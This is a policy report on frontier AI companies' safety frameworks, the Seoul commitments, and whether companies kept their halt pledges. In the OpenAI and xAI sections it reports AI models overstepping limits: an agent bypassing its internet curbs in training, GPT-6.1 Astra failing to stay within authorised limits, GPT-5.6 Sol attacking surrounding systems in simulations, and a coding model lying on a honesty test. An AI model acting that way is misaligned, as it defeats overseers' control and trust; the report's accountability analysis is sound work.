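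Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. No company reached 50 per cent in any of the four areas. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than half marks for a clear policy on pausing development.

The researchers then added up the highest score any company had earned on each criterion, using the same weights. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by borrowing from existing frameworks. Companies outside the five leading American developers earned the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for instance, was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk, and Amazon described its security in the most detail.

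The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, at 20 against 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks and nuclear operators but have not. The gap was narrower in risk analysis, at 17 against 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for estimating these risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest another reason smaller companies did well, which is that they may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

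The totals are low partly because of the standard, which the researchers call aspirational and which draws on industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking is more useful than the totals, but small differences in it mean little. For example, Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind reverses in other assessments that also count research and published test results.

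Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both scored lower as a result. xAI's February draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but by August the company said only that it "may" show vetted experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils in its governance section with "appropriate governance function". It also dropped a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its thresholds. Neither company explained these changes clearly, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or simply wanted more freedom. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long justification when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

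### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, staff used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey to gather evidence on nine companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. A panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, gave letter grades against fixed standards, and the institute averaged them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu answered the survey. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition.

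Seven of the nine companies have signed the Seoul commitments. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, received D- and F for their frameworks.

| Signatory | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
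| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI | No framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F | F |

The institute concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". It found that even the five companies with fuller frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The panel wanted OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the company's tests. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not determine which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

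These findings agree closely with those of Stelling and colleagues, but the two are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this part of the index, although the panel did its own grading. The panel also judged newer documents than Stelling and colleagues did. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and Anthropic stayed in first place even though the panel criticised the 2026 version for retreating from earlier promises.

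The index is harder to check than the SaferAI study. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. Some grades also reflect more than the company's own choices. Zhipu has no framework but received a D- for that category, only one step below xAI, which has published one. Zhipu's grade was largely due to the reviewers taking Chinese regulation into account.

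### How the companies defend their frameworks

The companies mainly answer the charge of vagueness by saying that nobody can yet be more precise. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It instead asks developers to make a strong case for safety, and admits that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good case. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because the science is young and this leaves it more flexibility.

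This is a reasonable defence for the missing probabilities, since even the best frameworks scored poorly on risk analysis, but it does not explain the gaps in governance. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on appointing an executive responsible for risk and seven scored zero on internal audit, though neither step requires better science.

Stelling and colleagues suggest another defence of the companies: a framework may serve mainly to help a company develop its own methods, in which case loose wording and frequent revision are useful. But in the Seoul commitments the companies also promised public accountability, and loose wording weakens it by letting a company claim to have kept its promise whatever it does.

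### What documents cannot show

A company's practice may be better than its framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. In November the company said it had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). Neither assessment covers measures introduced after its evidence closed. The November account also leaves some discretion, since OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

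A company's practice can also be worse than its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's February draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework a month after releasing the model.

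A high score does not prove that a company's thresholds are sensible. Stelling and colleagues give credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Public grades may also encourage companies to write impressive promises for the sake of their reputation. The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct but has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights.

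External evaluators with access to a company's records could check whether it follows its framework. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression.

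## The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous

Seoul signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the company's own thresholds. To keep that promise, a company needs a threshold set before it knew what the model could do, and a test that shows whether the model has crossed it. Someone in the company must then decide to stop, which may mean writing off a very expensive training run. Unless outsiders can check these steps, they will not know whether the company kept its promise.

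### How a company would decide to stop

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out most of this procedure. A model reaches its Critical threshold for cyberattack skills if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset trigger levels and may add deeper assessments by human experts. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

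Much of this depends on judgement. The framework puts no number on "many" systems, and the advisory group weighs all the evidence instead of following the test scores alone. Outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it.

A company could therefore keep or break the halt clause without outsiders noticing, because they cannot distinguish a model the company quietly abandoned from one it never built. They mostly have to judge compliance by how companies treat related promises, such as publishing test results and adding safeguards on time.

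### Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks. The relevant promises were paragraphs VII and VIII of the Seoul commitments, which cover public reporting and the role of outsiders. Without a report, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had compared the model with the company's risk thresholds.

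According to TIME, Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with detailed results. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but concluded that the model was not yet dangerous. By its own assessment, Google therefore had no duty to halt, but people had been using the model for more than a month before they could read the detailed results.

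The first complaints came within weeks. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July ministers faced a parliamentary question about Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, the minister who replied, said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed Google's updated safety framework (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She did not assess the model, although her government had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

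PauseAI UK, a group campaigning to pause development of the most powerful AI, then organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty-three British parliamentarians signed the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August. They accused the company of releasing the model without the transparency that paragraph VIII requires. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

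Google denied any breach. A spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google also told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that AISI had received the model only after its release.

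The company had used a different defence in April. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, called the release "experimental" and said Google had already run safety tests, which it would publish when the model went into full production. But by then Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. If a release on that scale does not count as deployment, a company could choose when its duties begin.

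The Seoul text supports a milder judgment of Google than the parliamentarians made. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline and does not require outside testing, and the British government is not Google's home government. But Google explained who had tested the model only after five months and an open letter. That explanation is the one thing signatories clearly commit to in paragraph VIII, so Google was at least late, even without a set deadline.

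Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was not a frontier model because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. This was a reasonable reading of the Seoul commitments, which cover only models that match the most advanced ones. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

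### OpenAI makes room for less careful rivals

On 15 April 2025, three weeks after the Gemini release, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a new provision under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

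The provision qualified OpenAI's main promise to withhold any model with High capabilities until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism the next day, but the critics objected to the provision itself and did not claim that OpenAI had broken a rule. OpenAI had also met the Seoul condition that companies publish such changes and give reasons for them. In the framework, it addressed the most likely objection by writing that it would keep its safeguards above the rival's level "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

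An example illustrates the argument for the provision. Suppose a rival released a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, with no filter on biology questions. Strict filters on an equally capable OpenAI model would then prevent few attacks, because an attacker could use the rival's model, but would still block some students and scientists. Loosening the filters might reduce safety only slightly and make the model more useful.

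The weakness of comparing safeguards with a rival's is that the least careful rival sets the minimum. If that rival has no filter, almost any filter is more protective. Another company could then apply the same reasoning to its own model, and each release would look harmless compared with what was already available. The models would also get different things right, so an attacker who failed with one might succeed with another.

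According to the framework's full text, the provision covers both High and Critical capabilities, and a rival need only develop such a system to trigger it. OpenAI could therefore lower the safeguards whose absence is supposed to halt development, although the halt clause has no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI does not appear to have used the provision so far. It promised to announce any adjustment, and its August and September 2026 posts about its most dangerous model do not mention one.

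### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic made this pledge eight months before the Seoul summit, and it came closer to the halt clause than any other company promise.

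Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get dangerous help from the model or steal it. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to send governments recommendations on detecting such threats early. For AI that could double the pace of AI research, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee safety on its own.

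Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement and a fourth, competition, in the policy itself:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** The company found that its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but felt that it had a weak case for asking others to follow.
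- **The political climate.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt governments and other companies to act. Instead, governments turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND has described its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".
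- **Competition.** If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Critics saw Anthropic as abandoning its promise once keeping it became a burden. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. She notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

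Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change on the grounds that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But if the people who run a test know that one result would stop the company's main product, they have a strong reason to find another result. Removing the automatic pause could make them more honest. Gallagher sees the same pressure as a reason to take the judgement away from the company.

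Anthropic's reasons for the change are not equally strong. Ambiguous test results justify caution, which Anthropic says it practised, but they are not by themselves a reason to drop the pause. The difficulty of the safeguards is not a reason either, because a pledge to pause is meant for cases where a company cannot make a model safe enough. The decision therefore rests on the claim that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world less safe. That could be true if its safety research reduces risk by more than its models add. But every frontier developer can make the same argument, and a company whose income depends on the conclusion is badly placed to judge it. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

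The new policy lets outsiders see and check more of Anthropic's reasoning, but it no longer includes a fixed rule for when the company must stop. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with reviews by independent experts in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

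Some promises now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will keep to parts of its industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under the Seoul text, each signatory accepted the halt clause regardless of what the others did. Anthropic published its changes and its reasons, as the text requires, but its announcement does not mention Seoul or explain how its conditional promise is compatible with the unconditional one it made there.

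### OpenAI and the disputed rule for GPT-5.3-Codex

In the same month, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cyberattack skills. The Preparedness Framework also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard before it uses such a model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model that is good at hacking from disabling the systems that restrict and monitor it.

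The Midas Project accused OpenAI of evading this rule. Gallagher writes that OpenAI said early in its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High level, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. According to The Midas Project, OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to a model that could also work for long periods without human direction, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher adds that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz examined the wording and did not find it ambiguous.

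The critics' reading fits the framework's text better than OpenAI's does. The column that lists the required safeguards does not make them conditional on long-range autonomy, and elsewhere the framework requires a separate report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High in any category. OpenAI's reading has some support in the risk column, which describes the possibility that a model escapes OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

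OpenAI's interpretation also has a practical problem, because if a safeguard applies only to models with an ability that nobody can measure, the company can always say the condition has not been met. This is the opposite of its usual practice. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It could have done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex by assuming that the model could work alone for long periods and applying the safeguards.

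The Midas Project has made similar charges against two other signatories. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. Google published no new risk evaluation and told The Midas Project that existing evaluations applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

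These disputes were about which models a rule covered, even where the threshold was a precise number. In each case the company decided this itself before the release, and no independent body could overrule it.

### OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra and shelves its successor

In August and September 2026, OpenAI made the most visible use so far of a published threshold. It had already responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face by suspending runs on its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

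In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack skills in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls and began to monitor all of the model's tool use.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, its first, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a file. The company believed its safeguards now made a release acceptable, but at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

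OpenAI's own tests gave it some grounds for confidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

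OpenAI's conduct is still hard to reconcile with its framework, which requires a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that lacked the new controls, and continued training and testing that had them. This complies if the controls announced in August met the Critical standard, but the August posts do not describe them that way. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it designated Astra under the 2025 thresholds, two weeks after saying it needed an approach broader than the current framework.

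A second round of pauses followed later in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent had got around the limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI then paused the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

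A few days after the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. In the tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI continued the series, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped or limited | What prompted it |
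|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models used code or internet tools | Incident |
| July to August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Incident, mainly |
| From 7 August | Astra work without the new security controls | Published threshold |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and threshold together |
| From 1 September | Access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Published threshold |
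| Late September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Incident |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test, with no published threshold |

OpenAI's two accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. In its 18 August post, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September it said the pause had followed the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. Either way, the broadest stops came after something had gone wrong, while the threshold led to narrower limits on a single model.

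The stops made under the threshold are better evidence that a safety framework can work as intended, because OpenAI had described the danger in writing more than a year earlier and acted before Astra was known to have caused harm. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The framework has no threshold for disobedience, but it treats evidence that a highly capable model follows instructions as one way to show that the model is safe. That argument would have been weaker for a model that exceeded its authority.

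OpenAI said that the new security requirements had delayed its research. But outsiders know about the pauses almost entirely from the company and from press reports. They cannot check what work continued during a pause, or whether the large training run that resumed on 28 August met the requirements OpenAI had set for it.

### Who invoked the Seoul commitments

Only the Google episode produced a public accusation based directly on the Seoul text. The parliamentarians relied on paragraph VIII, and Google referred to the commitments when it defended itself. Gallagher mentions the summit where companies promised to adhere to their frameworks, but she bases her charges on the frameworks. OpenAI's posts about Astra and Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 do not mention Seoul.

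Nobody in these disputes invoked the halt clause. One reason is that critics can make a more precise case from a company's own framework, which names particular tests and safeguards. Another may be that no one handles complaints under the Seoul text, as the minister's answer about Google suggested. The drawback of relying on a company's framework is that the company can rewrite it at any time, as Anthropic did, whereas no signatory can amend the Seoul text alone.

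## Zhipu AI and the other Chinese signatories

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, have not published safety frameworks. Critics therefore cannot quote these companies' own rules against them, as they could with OpenAI, xAI and Google. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), written for a conference in June 2026, still reported no frameworks from the three. However, Chinese companies have signed similar pledges at home, and Chinese law already requires them to assess many models before release.

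### Who the three companies are

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. By January 2025 it had the third-largest share of China's market for language models sold to businesses, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Zhipu signed the safety commitments at Seoul, although China did not join the heads of government's Seoul Declaration.

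The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so Singer does not attribute their absence to a lack of interest. He hoped that more of them would sign in Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western companies. MiniMax and 01.AI signed days before the Paris summit.

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that makes language models and video generators. The investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023, and in early 2025 he said it would stop training the largest models. If that is still true, 01.AI does not develop frontier AI, and almost none of the Seoul commitments apply to it.

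Zhipu is probably the closest of the three to the frontier. AISI's cyber tests put its GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, but that result doesn't show where MiniMax stands. As a rougher indication, SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, included Zhipu and MiniMax but not 01.AI in its 2026 review of nine leading Chinese developers.

### What they have published on severe risks

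Zhipu has disclosed the most, mainly by answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. The technical report on GLM-5, Zhipu's flagship model in the July 2026 index, gives a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. Zhipu presented the score as a measure of skill and did not say what level would be dangerous. The institute found no details of tests for biological or chemical risks, and its panel gave Zhipu an F for risk assessment.

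The survey answers describe more activity than the published documents do:

- Zhipu has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers.
- It commissioned no independent tests of its model before release.
- It trained a model specially to see how far it could go in deception or acting on its own, but did not do the same for biological weapons or cyberattacks.
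- It held a live emergency drill in the past year and can return every user to an earlier model within 12 hours.
- It has a written policy of telling a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" level, even if it will not release the model.

OpenAI said in the same survey that it had no written policy of this last kind. Zhipu's policy also implies that the company has decided, at least internally, what risk it considers unacceptable. Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments covers something similar, but Zhipu has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy would ever apply.

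These answers are Zhipu's own account. The survey form named GLM-4.6, an earlier model, so the answers about testing may not describe GLM-5. Zhipu also said it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control. It said it had not published the plan because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were uncertain, although other companies published frameworks while facing the same uncertainty.

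The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu a failing overall grade in July 2025. It raised the grade to D that December, noting that Zhipu had shared more about how it assesses risk, then lowered it to D- in July 2026. Yet Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has endorsed a stricter position than the leaders of the American companies. He signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it.

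Holistic AI, an outside vendor that sells AI testing, found that MiniMax's M2 model gave safe responses more than 99 per cent of the time and resisted every attempt to trick it, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. Claude 4.5 did equally well. These tests measure how reliably a model refuses, not what it could do for an attacker who removed the refusals, which anyone with the skill can try on an open-weight model such as M2.

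Zhipu and MiniMax also listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Listing rules require a company to tell investors about risks to its business, which differ from the risks its models pose to other people. A prospectus section on AI risk would meet the Seoul promise only if it set thresholds and explained what the company would do if its models reached them.

### The pledge that Chinese companies signed at home

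In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, none of which had signed at Seoul. Zhipu appears to have signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments. Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen companies as new signatories, and the Future of Life Institute lists Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba as signatories of the Chinese commitments.

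The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the effort. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced it. Singer argues that this backing gives the promises particular weight because Chinese companies usually follow government priorities. He also notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies might therefore treat the pledge as an early draft of regulation.

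Singer found the Chinese text similar to the Seoul commitments and identical in places, which suggested to him that Seoul had directly inspired it. In both, companies promise to have people attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to give staff responsibility for safety. The Chinese text is more demanding on data and infrastructure security. It also has a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which matters more in China because its leading developers publish their model weights.

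The main difference is that the Seoul commitments focus on red lines and what a company does when it reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it welcomed AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had done lasting damage.

The companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, and five more companies signed. According to Zhang and colleagues, under the new version signatories should assess the risk that people will abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk situations. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the changes as slight. Under the updated text, companies should also "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". This is the closest the text comes to setting a threshold, but the reported provisions do not cover what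 should happen when a model passes a baseline.

The renewal took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Beijing presents as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. Just before the renewal, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test models itself.

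| Seoul promise | AI Safety Commitments (2024, renewed 2025) | Agent convention (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout a model's life | Yes, including before release | Not among the reported measures |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | "Risk baselines", with no reported consequence | Not among the reported measures |
| Describe and apply safeguards | Yes, with more detail on data and infrastructure | Security against flaws and malicious use |
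| Halt clause | No equivalent reported | No equivalent reported |
| Assign responsibility inside the company | Yes | Better internal oversight |
| Report publicly | Yes, in general terms | Not among the reported measures |
| Explain the part outsiders play | Openness towards government and the public | Oversight by industry associations and the public |

A signatory of both texts might find that its new model can guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen, and that no filter reliably prevents this. Under the Chinese commitments, it should have run the tests that revealed the problem and should try to fix it. Only the Seoul text commits it to withholding the model if the fix fails.

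### The 2026 pledges on AI agents

Chinese companies signed two further pledges in 2026, both about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The China Internet Association released the first in July. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine (the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance) and 27 other companies signed it, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The pledge covers how agents collect, process and use personal data, so it has almost nothing in common with the Seoul commitments.

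CAICT led twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in launching the second pledge at the Wuzhen internet conference on 4 November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures. Some concern security, internal oversight and users' rights, while others promote the industry through shared infrastructure, common technical standards and wider use of agents in manufacturing. The list does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or stopping development.

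The founding companies agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee how they develop agents. On paper this goes further than paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, which lets a company state that outsiders play no part. But the report does not explain what the overseers could inspect, and some Chinese industry associations, such as the AI alliance, take guidance from the ministry that oversees CAICT. ChinaTechNews does not name Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI among the founders.

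### How often Chinese developers publish test results

SemiAnalysis tried to measure how much Chinese developers disclose in practice. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported the results in October.

| SemiAnalysis finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
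| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

A disclosure counted only if it gave a specific result for a named model from a test of harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count. Because a company could qualify with a toxicity score and no test for any severe risk, the 31 releases are an upper limit on how many had published tests of the dangers that the Seoul commitments address.

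The percentages probably make the leading models look worse than they are. Nine companies released 857 models, an average of about 95 each, so most cannot have been flagships. A small model counts as much as a company's most capable one, and the review goes back to 2021, before any of the pledges existed. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control together. This finding is more useful than the percentages because it does not depend on how many small models the companies released.

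SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major models, but they also release smaller models and updates, so the same count might give them a low percentage too. By SemiAnalysis's count, Chinese companies rarely publish results, but it is unclear how much less they publish than American ones.

They also do not show how much the companies test. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that developers could have tested privately, and some evidence suggests they do. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for cyberattack skills and the ability to copy themselves but has not published the results. CAICT tested fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025 and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise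 could obtain complete attack code.

A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety social enterprise, supports SemiAnalysis's general finding. Zhang and colleagues report that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers surveyed had published risk evaluation results. Private testing can still make a model safer, but the Seoul signatories promised public reporting so that outsiders would not have to rely on a company's assurances.

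### What Chinese law already requires

Chinese regulators control the release of models more directly than British regulators do. Since August 2023, companies have had to register a generative AI model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that can influence public opinion. Providers must also remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. In November 2026, British MPs were still asking for a regulator with power over deployment.

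The assessments focus on what a model says. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects individual rights and is reasonably reliable. A national standard of April 2025 divides these concerns into 31 categories of risk and sets numerical test thresholds. Most of these risks involve content, fairness or security. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators add mandatory tests for catastrophic risks.

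The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But the framework is guidance, and SemiAnalysis found that it places no mandatory duties on developers based on what their models can do.

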